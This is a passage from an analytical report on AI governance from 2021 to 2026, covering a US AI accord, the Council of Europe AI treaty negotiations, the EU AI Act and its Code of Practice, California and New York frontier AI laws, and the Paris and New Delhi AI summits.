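The Accord is stronger on one point, the external auditor. Companies had largely assessed themselves until then, and a permanent auditor could find faults that a published framework would not reveal. But the Accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an undemanding auditor or method. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued more broadly that the companies remain free to decide the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

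Advocacy groups had little visible part in the Accord. The reported guests were executives, and the outside auditor resembles something Dario Amodei of Anthropic had requested two weeks earlier. Amodei had wanted much more, including compulsory audits for every American frontier company and slower development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly agreed with him about the pace. According to Nautilus, the critic Gary Marcus pointed out that the Accord does not address the pace of development.

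### Do voluntary pledges lead to law or replace it?

Many advocates supported voluntary pledges as a first step. When seven companies made promises to President Biden's White House in July 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* that it hoped they would "set the stage for binding and detailed commitments". At Seoul, Hendrycks expected the commitments to help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and Bengio thought other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

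Events have partly proved them right. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly relies on the frameworks to hold companies to account, and California and New York have made them compulsory for the largest developers. Legislators could base the requirement on a document that companies were already producing, which made it harder for the industry to call it impossible.

Critics of the Accord fear it will help companies avoid regulation. Marcus called it an agreement "not to be regulated". The White House presented it while demands for legislation were growing, and Trump praised its "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a move away from the administration's June order, which had set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. The signatories say only that "it may make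 sense" to turn the four steps into law over time.

Some people consider self-regulation an advantage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the Accord a positive step in many ways but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Companies can revise a voluntary standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which matters when nobody yet knows which tests work. But companies have also used this freedom to remove the promises that would have been most burdensome to them.

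Progress from pledge to law was least steady in American federal policy. Biden followed the 2023 promises with an order that required companies to report on dangerous models. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in 2026 his White House obtained a second, less detailed set of promises. In both administrations, what followed the pledges depended mainly on the president's existing views on regulation. The states went ahead because their legislators were willing to act, and the Seoul frameworks gave them a text to start from.

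If a law based on the Seoul model requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, but lets the company set the thresholds, the company has a reason to write a vaguer framework. Without minimum thresholds, such a law could penalize a company for breaking its promise, but not for promising very little.

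## Binding rules made outside the summits, 2021 to 2026

On 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and human rights. Four days later, on the day the Seoul summit opened, EU ministers gave final approval to the AI Act, which covers most uses of AI. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in 2025, and Illinois also has one, SB 315. These rules vary widely in strength. The treaty has still not entered into force, while the AI Act already gives officials the right to examine a company's models.

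### An open committee, then a closed one

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its expert committee finished the preparatory work for the treaty in December 2021. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), civil society observers took part in all the committee's meetings for two years and worked with national delegations on its proposals. The committee's final report recommended the same rules for governments and companies.

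A new Committee on AI began negotiating the treaty in April 2022. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists the participants, who included the Council's 46 member states, observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, technology companies and civil society groups. Companies and civil society groups could attend but not vote, according to the terms of reference in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

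That September the committee set up a smaller drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty. Observers could still attend the full committee, as AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* explained, but most of the drafting happened in the smaller group.

Accounts differ on how the drafting came to be closed. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes a January 2023 report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee had taken no formal decision, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had written one into the minutes. But the committee's list of decisions from January 2023, quoted in De Capitani's *The CoE Convention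 on AI*, refers to a decision taken at the September meeting. It also records that the committee heard the observers' complaints and chose "not to revise" the arrangement. So even if the secretariat overstepped in September, the negotiating states knowingly kept the arrangement in January. The claim about the American role is plausible but rests on anonymous sources. Verfassungsblog gives another reason, that the organisers were copying the way the Council of Europe had drafted its cybercrime convention in 2001.

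Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of parliament, gives the best account of the effects. She followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) reports that she could submit written proposals and speak in the full committee, but could not enter the drafting group either. The drafting group settled the treaty's scope at the very end and sent it to the full committee with "no time for meaningful analysis and debate". Before the last meeting, De Capitani, a board member of an NGO that took part, had predicted that observers would get less than 24 hours with the revised text.

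Technology companies had the same formal status as the NGOs and were also outside the drafting group. Their advantage was that several governments in the group already shared their goals.

### The fight over private companies

The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Britain wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies. Only Britain belongs to the Council of Europe, so the other four had no vote on adopting the treaty, but the organisation badly wanted their signatures, which gave them leverage. Talks stalled in late January 2024, when the United States threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

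Industry publicly supported the American position. During that same January meeting, US secretary of state Antony Blinken received a letter urging him to reject binding standards for private industry. The letter, published by the American software trade association SIIA (2024), warned against giving up American regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". The American position was already known a year earlier, so the letter cannot have caused it and could at most have made it harder for Blinken to compromise.

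Rights groups wrote to Blinken as well. They argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could exempt itself from those parts without asking everyone else to give up protections. A letter on the website of Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, urged the American delegation to promote the same priorities abroad as the Biden administration did at home. It quoted the administration's statement that voluntary company commitments were only a first step towards binding obligations.

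CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* describes an opposing EU proposal with no default exemption for companies. By December 2023 the draft contained several options, including full coverage of the private sector, which Ævarsdóttir supported. Later versions added opt-out clauses. The compromise reached in March sets no default. Each party must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice and can change it at any time.

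The text's coverage of private companies became modestly stronger between the first draft and the last. The first draft covered only AI operated by public bodies, as Statewatch noted when it published the document. Critics who compare the result with the expert committee's recommendations see a retreat on this point. De Capitani sees a steady weakening of the text from the first draft onwards, and he is right about several other provisions, including an article on prohibited AI practices that later drafts dropped. The EU probably deserves most of the credit for the stronger coverage, because it was in the drafting group and its signature mattered. NGOs had argued throughout for covering private companies, and their work on the earlier expert report helped make full coverage a respectable position.

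### What the NGOs asked for and what they got

Before the July 2023 draft came out, observers set out their main demands in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, represented a wider body of international NGOs in the talks. Civil society groups also wrote an open letter in March 2024, focusing on companies and national security. The table compares these demands with the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature.

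| Request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Equal coverage of the public and private sectors | Full rules for public bodies; each party chooses how to deal with companies |
| No blanket exemption for national security or defence | Parties need not apply the treaty to national security; defence is outside it |
| Clear criteria for banning unacceptable AI | Each party must "assess the need" for a ban |
| Impact assessments that the public can read | Parties must ensure that risks are assessed and documented; no general duty to publish |
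| Effective redress | People can complain to a competent authority |
| Protection of health and the environment as a principle | A mention in the preamble |

The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model largely outside the treaty's scope. Amnesty International objected to the research exemption, but the NGOs focused most of their public effort on the other two exemptions.

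The NGOs did not secure a ban on even one use of AI, although they had the support of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, which sat in the EU's own delegation. Days before the talks closed, EDPS (2024) complained that the draft had no "red lines", although the idea had received very broad support in the earlier expert committee.

The last attempt to change the text went through the Parliamentary Assembly, where the NGOs had much better access. Amnesty and the wider NGO body sent recommendations, and Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed amendments that took up several of them. The amendments would have narrowed the security exemption, protected whistleblowers and given people a right to human review. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by CAIDP, another NGO in the talks, congratulated the Assembly for listening. But the Assembly could only advise,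 and the governments adopted the treaty a month later with none of these changes.

NGOs disagreed about the convention's value. Global Partners Digital was "cautiously optimistic" in *The world’s first treaty on AI* (2024) and considered the compromise on companies undoubtedly better than leaving them out. ECNL, writing in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), thought the vague wording left serious doubts about enforcement. Both were probably right, since a flexible duty to deal with companies is better than none but lets a government do very little.

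The same organisation handled the same subject first with observers in every meeting and then with observers outside the drafting. The text moved away from the observers' requests after they were excluded, but the exclusion may not be the cause. The work had also passed from experts writing recommendations to negotiators writing duties for their own governments, and states tend to become more cautious at that point whoever is watching. The closed sessions certainly prevented NGOs from responding to the final compromise, though a response probably would not have persuaded the US government.

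### Signed by twenty states, ratified by none

The treaty, formally the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

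The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more are needed, including at least three from member states.

Even then, the convention may change little for companies in the EU. When it ratified the convention, the EU declared that it would apply the rules to private companies through the AI Act, which already bound them. Norway promised to apply the convention's principles to companies directly. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they would be.

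Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government that signs can claim to support the first binding AI treaty without having to change its own laws yet. Ratification takes parliamentary time, and after entry into force the parties would meet regularly to monitor how each country applied the treaty. Jimoh's term fits the present situation because the convention, parts of which the NGOs influenced, is binding in form but for now has roughly the practical effect of a declaration.

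### How the EU AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, classified the risk of AI systems by their use. A system for screening job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. A large language model has no fixed use, so its developer might have no duties. A small firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool could then have all the duties without knowing how the model had been trained.

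Before the draft appeared, the Future of Life Institute commented on the Commission's white paper and organised an open letter from European AI researchers. It then focused on the gap in the draft. The table lists its main interventions alongside the changes to the law.

| Date | Future of Life Institute | Legislative text |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | The Commission's draft has no rules for general-purpose AI |
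| August 2021 | Asks for the Act to cover general-purpose systems | |
| November 2021 | | A draft from EU governments names these systems but largely exempts them |
| May 2022 | | A French draft applies some of the strict duties to them |
| December 2022 | | Governments adopt a version of those duties, leaving the details to the Commission |
| June 2023 | | Parliament adds duties for foundation models, large models that can serve many purposes |
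| July 2023 | Sends recommendations for the final talks | |
| November 2023 | Opposes an exemption for foundation models | France, Germany and Italy propose codes of conduct for them |
| December 2023 | | Negotiators agree binding duties for all general-purpose models, with more for the most powerful |

The first response to the Institute's request was an exemption for general-purpose AI in November 2021, which went against what the Institute wanted. A commenter in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the exemption would let companies avoid checks on the systems that most needed them. But the commenter also saw an opportunity, because once the Act had a separate article on general-purpose AI, legislators could add duties to it, which they did within six months.

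The date of the French draft is the best evidence for the Future of Life Institute's influence, because the draft preceded the release of ChatGPT by half a year and public excitement about chatbots can't explain it. NEWS.am relays a Politico report that the Institute had influenced some of the Act's most disputed parts, winning arguments against Google and Microsoft. Politico found wide agreement that the group had been effective in Brussels, including among people who worried that its concerns were a distraction. The Institute also ran a public website that tracked and analyzed the Act's progress, which was useful even to people with no interest in its views.

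Researchers and some governments had noticed the same gap as the Institute, however, and France had its own reasons for writing the May 2022 text. By 2023 rights groups wanted much the same thing. AI Now and others argued in a policy brief with more than 50 signatories that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had also drawn wide attention to the subject, and probably did more than any advocate to strengthen Parliament's version. The Institute's claim is therefore strongest for 2021 and 2022, when few others were pushing for the change, and weaker after that.

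### Company lobbying and the revolt of November 2023

Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels watchdog critical of industry lobbying. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society had 12 and researchers had one. In the European Parliament, corporate interests accounted for 66 per cent of members' declared meetings on AI that year, up from 56 per cent between 2019 and 2022.

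The difference in spending is also large, though it is harder to tell how much of it relates to this law. The same watchdog and its German partner LobbyControl put the digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying in 2023 at about €113 million a year. That figure covers all subjects, including privacy and competition law, and there is no matching total for civil society. The Future of Life Institute had only a few staff working on the Act.

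American companies mostly argued that duties should fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose, not on its developer. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. TIME also found that some wording OpenAI had proposed appeared in the version of the AI Act that Parliament approved.

Early in 2023, the watchdog predicted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* that legislators would postpone the question of general-purpose AI, an outcome it called "a win for Big Tech". It had good evidence about the companies' access, but its prediction was wrong, and by December the Act included duties for general-purpose AI. That result fits the survey by Tallberg and colleagues, in which money and staff had no systematic effect.

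Two European start-ups came closer to removing the duties than the American companies did. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg had both lobbied against strict rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The start-ups could argue that regulation would leave Europe dependent on American technology, which Google, as an American company, could hardly do.

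The Future of Life Institute called voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation" in *Protect the EU AI Act*. Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the duties, which they could do because the law needed Parliament's consent. Under the December compromise, all developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test these models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold only a few models had reached at the time.

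The Institute got much of what it wanted. Its recommendations for the final talks, in Future of Life Institute (2023), covered foundation models, an EU-level AI Office and independent assessments. The Act covers the models, and the Commission set up the office. But the Institute did not get compulsory outside assessment before release, because developers may still assess their own models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the Act's approach as a significant move from reactive to proactive regulation, but raises doubts about its enforceability and democratic legitimacy.

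### The Code of Practice and the power to enforce

The Act leaves a lot of detail to a Code of Practice, which shows developers how they can comply. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting when it began in September 2024. Independent experts led the work, including Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report. They published three drafts for comment before the final version of 10 July 2025.

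Access was wide but uneven. Companies that built the models met the chairs in separate workshops, while most civil society groups sent written comments and asked questions in large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this privileged the companies. The Commission could reply that the code was for those companies and had to be technically workable. That justifies asking them how a test works, but is a weaker reason to give them extra chances to argue about which risks to test for.

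Meyer (2025) reported that in March 2025 members of the European Parliament who had helped to write the Act feared the Commission was preparing to weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. They were particularly unhappy that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

The final code favoured the severe-risk camp over the rights camp. Developers of the most powerful models must always assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They have to consider threats to fundamental rights only when they look for further risks. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases, which the Act did not require. Bengio's role as an insider is a plausible reason for this emphasis on severe risks. But companies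 already tested for most of the four dangers under their own frameworks, so this part of the code was also the easiest for them to accept.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, along with about 20 smaller firms. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the law, whereas the Seoul pledges had no legal requirement behind them.

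The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself or have experts do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the EU market. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these powers. The effect of the EU's powers will depend on whether the Commission uses them against large American companies whose government objects.

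### What the American states kept and what they dropped

In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it helps draft the text and campaigns for it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 with Encode, a youth-led group, and Economic Security Action California, which works on economic inequality. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

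Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, used the report to expand a new one, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored both bills, joined on SB 53 by the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, supported New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

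| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped before the final version | Independent audits from 2030 | The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models; fines of up to $30 million |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report when they release a model | A safety framework |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
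| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Both laws apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The fines are small for companies that size, but a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would be embarrassing and could reveal internal documents.

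The American advocates had closer access than the NGOs in Strasbourg, since they worked on the bills from the start. Their influence is also clearer, because neither governor had proposed these duties and the legislatures acted on bills that the groups had promoted. But their influence had limits, since each state dropped a requirement that would have let someone other than the developer judge whether a model was safe enough. The remaining provisions largely turn the content of the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

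### Did the companies simply accept the rules?

A legislature has several advantages over a summit for advocates. It can make law without every participant's agreement, and it has to work from a written bill. Members can propose amendments, and their votes go on record. When the Future of Life Institute lost the first round in the EU, it could try again with another government and then with Parliament. Parliament approved its own version of the Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, which gave its negotiators a public position to defend. At Bletchley, the host wrote the first draft in private, and anyone outside the negotiations had no second chance to influence the text.

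The procedures differed in how much they gave.

| | AI summits | Council of Europe | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make the result binding | Nobody | Each state, by ratifying | Parliament and governments together | Legislature and governor |
| Public drafts | None at Bletchley | Some | Each side's position, but not every text in the final talks | Successive versions of the bill |
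| Can elected members amend? | No | No, the Assembly only advises | Yes | Yes |

On this comparison, the legal form of the result matters less than whether a sympathetic member can force a change. The Council of Europe was writing binding law and published some of its drafts, but the Assembly's amendments failed because governments could ignore them.

Another possible explanation, which does not depend on advocates or procedures, is that legislators only wrote down what the industry was ready to accept. By 2024 and 2025 the largest AI companies had safety frameworks and had promised at Seoul to follow them. The American cases fit this explanation fairly well. Most large developers opposed SB 1047, which failed. SB 53 required less, and Anthropic endorsed it days before the final vote. OpenAI had wanted California to treat companies that followed the EU's code as complying with state rules,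 which suggests it was already prepared to accept something similar.

But industry was divided even there. In 2025, investors and some companies pressed Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all, until the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. A political fund with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later campaigned against Alex Bores, the assembly member who had written the RAISE Act, which suggests that its donors had not accepted such rules. Anthropic's support was also partly a response to the legislation, because a company choosing between SB 53 and another SB 1047 might well prefer the milder bill.

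The explanation fits Europe much less well. In 2022 and 2023, American companies, two European start-ups and finally three governments tried to keep binding duties off general-purpose models. The duties passed anyway and took effect a year after the EU AI Act entered into force. By then, most of the large developers had agreed to the code of practice. Meta had not, but the Act still applies to it.

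## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: wider participation and weaker safety commitments

While legislators in Brussels and several American states were making binding rules for AI companies, the summits moved away from safety. France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Far more people attended than at Bletchley, and more governments signed the resulting statements. But the signatories made no new commitments on severe AI risks and set no deadlines.

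### What the attendance figures count

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, give the attendance as 100 at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 recorded participants in New Delhi. The Bletchley figure counts delegates at a small closed meeting, while the New Delhi figure includes members of the public who came for talks and a trade exhibition. India's summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation.

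Hardly any of these people could change the text that governments signed, because officials had settled the wording before the summit opened. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the European Commission negotiated the Paris statement for the EU, discussed drafts with member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, and submitted the final version on 4 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) confirms that all the member states had approved it by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

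The New Delhi timetable was similar. In mid-January 2026 the Commission was still announcing its intention to enter discussions on a declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026). By 10 February, six days before the first visitors arrived, member states had a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). That draft matches the final declaration except for spelling and other small corrections.

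Advocates who wanted to change either text therefore had to reach officials in January or earlier, which fits Rietig's finding about early advice. This was difficult because the EU marked its drafts as restricted, so groups outside government could see them only if somebody leaked them.

### How France prepared the Paris summit

France divided the summit into five work streams: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, was now one part of the stream on trust.

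Outsiders had more formal roles than before. More than 10,000 people and about 200 organisations took part in a public consultation that the organisers ran in the autumn of 2024. The Future Society helped to run it and had closer access than most groups because it collected the comments that officials would read. A steering committee and working groups also included civil society. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of the governance group, reported in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations had met for seven months.

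The group's task was to map the fields and needs of AI governance. A version of the summit text dated 7 February, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a sentence that seems to refer to this work: "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the final statement, governments instead take note of "efforts and discussions" in international forums. This is the only substantive change between the two versions, and it is unclear who asked for it. Ten civil society groups, after seven months with the best access any summit had offered, lost their clearest mark on the text in the last three days. The co-chairs released their conclusions separately, but the signatories did not endorse them.

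Advocates also organised their own events. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new body of researchers, held its first conference in Paris the week before the summit. PauseAI's supporters protested there and in other cities. More than 100 civil society organisations signed a statement on the environment. Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit* summarises it in five demands, including a phase-out of fossil fuels and limits on computing. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, Linda Griffin of Mozilla said the fringe events allowed "freer conversations", where people could speak angrily about how few companies control AI.

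The largest announcements at the Paris summit were about investment. President Emmanuel Macron had announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and AI projects just before the summit, and European governments and companies together committed about €200 billion. DW reported that Macron, the Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the American vice president JD Vance all complained of red tape, although Macron added that AI needed rules if people were to trust it. *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights*, by the rights group ARTICLE 19, argued that the summit paid lip service to rights while governments turned towards deregulation.

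The deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul fell on the opening day of the Paris summit, which made it a natural moment to ask for them. The summit's programme did not include that follow-up, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI.

### The Paris statement and what groups had asked for

Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris summit statement dated 30 January and criticized it for barely mentioning AI risks. In the final version, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. The governments praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They do not mention loss of control, weapons, or the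 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's team had published less than two weeks earlier.

The table compares the statement with some of the requests open at the time. The second and third come from civil society groups that Computer Weekly interviewed after Seoul.

| Request | Paris statement |
|---|---|
| An international halt to training the most powerful models (PauseAI) | None |
| Mandatory safety commitments from companies | The voluntary commitments "noted" |
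| Wider participation by workers and others whom AI affects | Recognition of the need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" |
| Shared thresholds for severe risks (promised by governments at Seoul) | None |
| Limits on computing and a phase-out of fossil fuels (environmental statement) | Shared knowledge about energy use, and an observatory with the International Energy Agency |

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, and many safety advocates agreed. Groups with broader concerns did better, since the text covers rights, jobs and energy, but they too had hoped for more. Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* on 4 February that the drafts were scaling back ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. Safety was not among the reported cuts, which suggests,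 but doesn't prove, that negotiators had little safety content left to remove by then.

None of the commitments in the statement has a date. The one that comes closest to being concrete is to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel at the United Nations. But governments had already agreed to both in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, and in Paris they only "reaffirmed" that commitment.

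### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Fifty-eight states, the EU and the African Union Commission signed, including China and India. The United States and Britain did not.

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the statement, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Vance's speech is the best available guide to its thinking. Vance (2025) said in *Remarks* that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The reported American objection to the statement itself was to its references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to Alliance News' *UK appears not to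 have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit*. So the Trump administration probably refused for reasons that had little to do with the statement's few lines on safety.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but objected that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A minister repeated this almost word for word five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street denied following the United States: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest."

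Taken at face value, the government's explanation is close to the safety groups' objection that the statement said too little about danger. But not everyone believed it, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with "our US partners".

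Britain's conduct a year later makes its official explanation harder to accept. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has nothing on national security and does not use the word "governance". If those two gaps were why Britain rejected the Paris text, it should have rejected this one too. The United States, which had not endorsed the Paris text, also endorsed New Delhi's. Britain may have lowered its expectations of summits, but the pattern fits a wish to stay close to Washington better than it fits the stated reasons.

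### Working groups and a closed leaders' day in New Delhi

India organised its summit around seven themes, which it called chakras, or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. It set up working groups and expert engagement groups, and accredited events that other organisations ran before the summit. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, helped hold one of these events in Geneva on 8 December 2025 (Komaitis and Hickock, 2025, *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*). The official programme in New Delhi also included civil society sessions.

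The New Delhi summit became less open on its fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the organisers did not let civil society attend. Alanoca and Okolo also relay a complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, that the summit's overlap with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan kept some people away. Nelson was speaking on a panel in a far-off room, in the last session of the last day.

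The exclusion of civil society groups drew more criticism than anything else about participation in New Delhi, but it probably didn't affect the declaration, because officials had finished the text nine days earlier. The groups did lose the chance to talk to the ministers and staff who will negotiate the next one.

### What the endorsers agreed to

By 24 February, 89 countries had endorsed the declaration, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Accounts often overstate the number of countries as more than 90. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that three more countries had joined by 24 February. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed it.

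The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has a section for each of the seven themes. Most sections end with a document or platform that governments "take note of" or "recognize". These include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions, and a shared library of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. The declaration describes nearly all of them as voluntary, and some as "voluntary and non-binding". A government could therefore endorse the declaration and ignore every item in it without breaking a promise.

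The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "human rights". Its section on secure and trusted AI covers the security of AI systems and "industry-led voluntary measures". The table compares the declaration with its predecessors from Bletchley and Paris.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
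| United States and Britain | Both signed | Neither signed | Both signed |
| Severe risks | Possible "catastrophic" harm | No specific severe risk | None |
| Access for poorer countries | A lesser theme | A main priority | The central theme |
| Duty with a date | To meet again in 2024 | None | None |

AI companies separately made two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, one is to share data on how people use AI, and the other is to test models in more languages and cultures. The testing is useful to the many people whose languages developers have neglected. Neither promise commits companies to hold back a model that is too dangerous, as the Seoul promise did.

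*The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, by the Cape Town policy research centre Research ICT Africa, is a fair summary of the outcome, though some of its details are wrong. It credits the declaration with wider support from a more representative group of countries, but calls the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It adds that Seoul produced promises of safety institutes and Paris a coalition on AI and the environment, while New Delhi produced no new coalition of governments. The paper also says the signatories committed to adopt frameworks for sovereign AI and cross-border digital infrastructure, but the declaration contains no such commitment. Its breakdown of signatories, 75 per cent from the Global South and 35 per cent from the Global North, adds up to 110 per cent.

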